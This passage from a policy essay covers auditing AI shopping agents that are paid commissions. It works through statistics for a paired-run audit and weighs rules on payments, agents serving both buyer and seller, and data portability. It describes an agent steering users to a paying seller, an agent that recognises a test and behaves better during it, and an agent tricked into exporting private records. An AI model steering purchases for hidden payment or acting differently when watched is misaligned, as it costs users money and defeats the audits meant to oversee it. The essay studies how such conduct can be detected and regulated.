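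*z* = (150 − 90)/√(150 + 90) = 60/15.5 ≈ 3.9

Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about once in 9,000 audits. The same totals would be weaker evidence if the agent had switched more often. With 860 switches, the most those totals allow, *z* would be only 2.0, and chance alone would produce such an imbalance about 4 percent of the time.

The commission therefore raised the paying seller's share by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 9 points. Each diverted purchase costs the user $12 more, so the average loss is 6 percent of $12, or 72 cents a purchase. Over a million purchases, users would lose about $720,000, with a plausible range of about $360,000 to $1.1 million.

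Detecting a smaller bias takes a larger audit. If the agent switched just as often but the true gap were one point, the auditor would need about 19,000 pairs for an 80 percent chance of finding it. An auditor could run software through the same deal 38,000 times, but could not do that with a GPO's human negotiator.

Such a test needs careful setup. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment, an early version gave a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7 percent, though the original results implied about 65 percent. The model that classified the replies had reached its text limit before answering, so the program marked every reply as unclear. They now recommend publishing the working code and storing every reply. Auditing a buying agent is easier because a purchase needs no interpretation.

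### What the audit can miss

The agent may recognize a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years in emissions tests. To make the test harder to recognize, the provider could use real purchases and withhold information about commissions from the agent in a random 1 percent of them. The auditor would then compare those purchases with the rest.

A bias from training would appear in both runs, so the paired test would not measure it. In the example, the agent buys the $107 headphones 40 percent of the time even when nobody pays a commission. If the two products are equally good, that costs users another $4.80 a purchase on average. The auditor could look for the cause by swapping the brand names on the two products. If the agent's preference follows the name, it probably learned to favor the brand. Even then, the audit would not show whether the company intended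 this. Hadfield and Koh point out that even developers can't be sure what a trained model is optimizing for.

Outside auditors also can't switch off a commission inside someone else's system, and the provider can withdraw or alter the model they tested. Maier and colleagues could reach only two of the four OpenAI models in the original flight experiment. One, GPT-4o, recommended the sponsored flight 45 percent of the time, whereas the original results implied about 71 percent. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had changed the model but kept its name. Auditors therefore need to repeat an audit whenever the model changes.

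Finally, the test keeps prices fixed. If every seller pays a $5 commission and raises its price by $5 to cover it, the higher prices appear in both runs. The agent could then pass the audit even though its users are paying for the commissions.

### Payments under any name

A stricter safeguard would ban payments that depend on which seller the agent chooses, or require the provider to pass them on to users in full. Either rule would remove the provider's reason to prefer the seller that pays. With full pass-through, the user who bought the $107 headphones would get $5 back. The headphones would still cost $7 more than the other pair, but the provider would gain nothing by choosing them.

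Companies can get around a rule that names particular payments by renaming the payments, as with PBMs' rebates. Magaziner's bill therefore defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data, preferential access or anything else of value that influences an AI's answer. The definition covers instructions and training data that a seller has funded, and answers that leave out a competitor.

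But the bill requires only disclosure, and experiments with human advisers suggest that disclosure is a weak remedy. Much of the bill also applies only if the payment influences the answer, which a provider can deny. A paired-run audit could test that denial.

A definition based on economic effect also creates uncertainty. Suppose a retailer sells computing to an AI company at a discount. The discount might be an ordinary business deal or a payment for recommendations, and a regulator would have to estimate what the computing was worth. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by listing common payments that always count, such as affiliate commissions, and keeping the broad definition for everything else.

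### Would a ban end free access?

Sellers' money helps fund free AI assistants. Without it, providers might charge everyone or offer free users a worse service. Ji and colleagues showed with a mathematical model that some people might then get no useful service.

This is a serious objection to banning all ads, but a much weaker one to banning payments for the agent's choice. In the audit example, the provider earns the $5 commission on 46 percent of purchases, or $2.30 on average. It would have earned $2.00 if the agent had ignored the commission. Steering brings the provider an extra 30 cents a purchase but costs users 72 cents.

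If the provider promised to ignore commissions, it would probably lose the $2.00, because the seller would have little reason to keep paying. A flat fee of $2.30 on every purchase, whichever seller wins, would bring in the same income without favoring any seller. But sellers would probably add some of the fee to their prices, and the provider would still earn more when people bought more. Owens and Law report that shoppers who used Walmart's AI assistant spent about 35 percent more than those who did not, though keen shoppers may be more likely to use it.

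A provider can also sell ads that are clearly separate from the agent's choices. Even these ads have a downside for users. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27 percent said ads would make them less willing to use personalization, and an agent that knows less about its users will serve them less well. Warner's draft would also limit this income by forbidding agents to use customers' data for advertising. The draft expressly allows fees from users, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects its duties to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees.

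The best compromise is probably to allow separate, labeled ads and uniform fees, while banning payments that vary with the agent's choice. Lawmakers could be stricter about loans, investments and medical products, where one bad recommendation can cost a user far more than a year's subscription.

### Separate agents for buyers and sellers

A provider that runs the agents on both sides of a deal can favor one side with a small change to the agents' instructions. Many American states let one real estate agent represent both buyer and seller if both consent, although Owens and Law, who make the comparison, say one agent cannot do so. But informed consent to such an arrangement with AI agents means little if neither client can see the instructions.

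Full separation would bar an AI company from serving both sides of the same negotiation. In a concentrated market, this would disrupt many negotiations. If three companies each served a third of buyers and a third of sellers, the same company would be on both sides of a third of all negotiations. In each of those, one party would have to switch to another company's agent, which might be worse.

A milder rule would let both sides use the same underlying model but require separate operators, instructions and data stores. It would also forbid fees that depend on closing the deal. Warner's draft requires none of this. It lets the FTC write special terms for agents that belong to a large platform, and the platform would have to give rival agents equivalent access. That protects competing agents more than it protects a buyer whose agent has the same owner as the seller's.

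### Taking one's history elsewhere

Users can leave a disloyal agent more easily if a new one can learn their tastes quickly. A right to move would require the provider to export a person's preferences, past purchases and instructions in a form a rival can use. The People-First Chatbot Act would give users their chat logs in a portable, machine-readable format and forbid companies to retaliate by raising prices or offering worse service.

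European law already gives people a right to move data they have provided from one company to another. That right doesn't clearly cover what a company has inferred about them, such as how much extra they will pay for comfort. Those inferences may be both the most useful data for a new agent and the data the old provider most wants to keep.

Warner's draft bill would help people use a new agent after switching, because platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to let the agent in. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that the technical conditions for such a system are not yet in place. The bill would require NIST to find or write the necessary standards within 180 days.

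Portability creates a security risk because a thief who tricks one agent into exporting its records could get years of private conversations. Limited, revocable permissions would reduce this risk, and the draft asks for standards on both. A right to leave also does little for users who can't tell that their agent bargains badly, or who find that every rival takes the same payments.

### A say in sharing the savings

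These rules don't determine how to divide a gain that many users produced together. If pooling 100,000 headphone orders cuts the price from $95 to $85, the gain is $1 million. The provider might deserve part of it for its work. The rest could go equally to every buyer, or a larger share could go to those who committed early and so made the group's promise to buy credible.

A provider could let elected users see the accounts and vote on the rule. The three bills in Congress don't require this. It could also fail, as it sometimes has in cooperatives and unions. Few users would vote when only $10 is at stake, and long-serving representatives could grow close to the company.

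A randomly chosen panel of users serving short terms would avoid some of these problems. If the provider paid 100 users $500 each to study the accounts and choose a rule, the panel would cost $50,000, or 50 cents per buyer. That is a lot for one order of headphones but little for a year of pooled purchases. The panel would need its own adviser, because otherwise its only source of information about the savings would be the provider, which wants to keep them.
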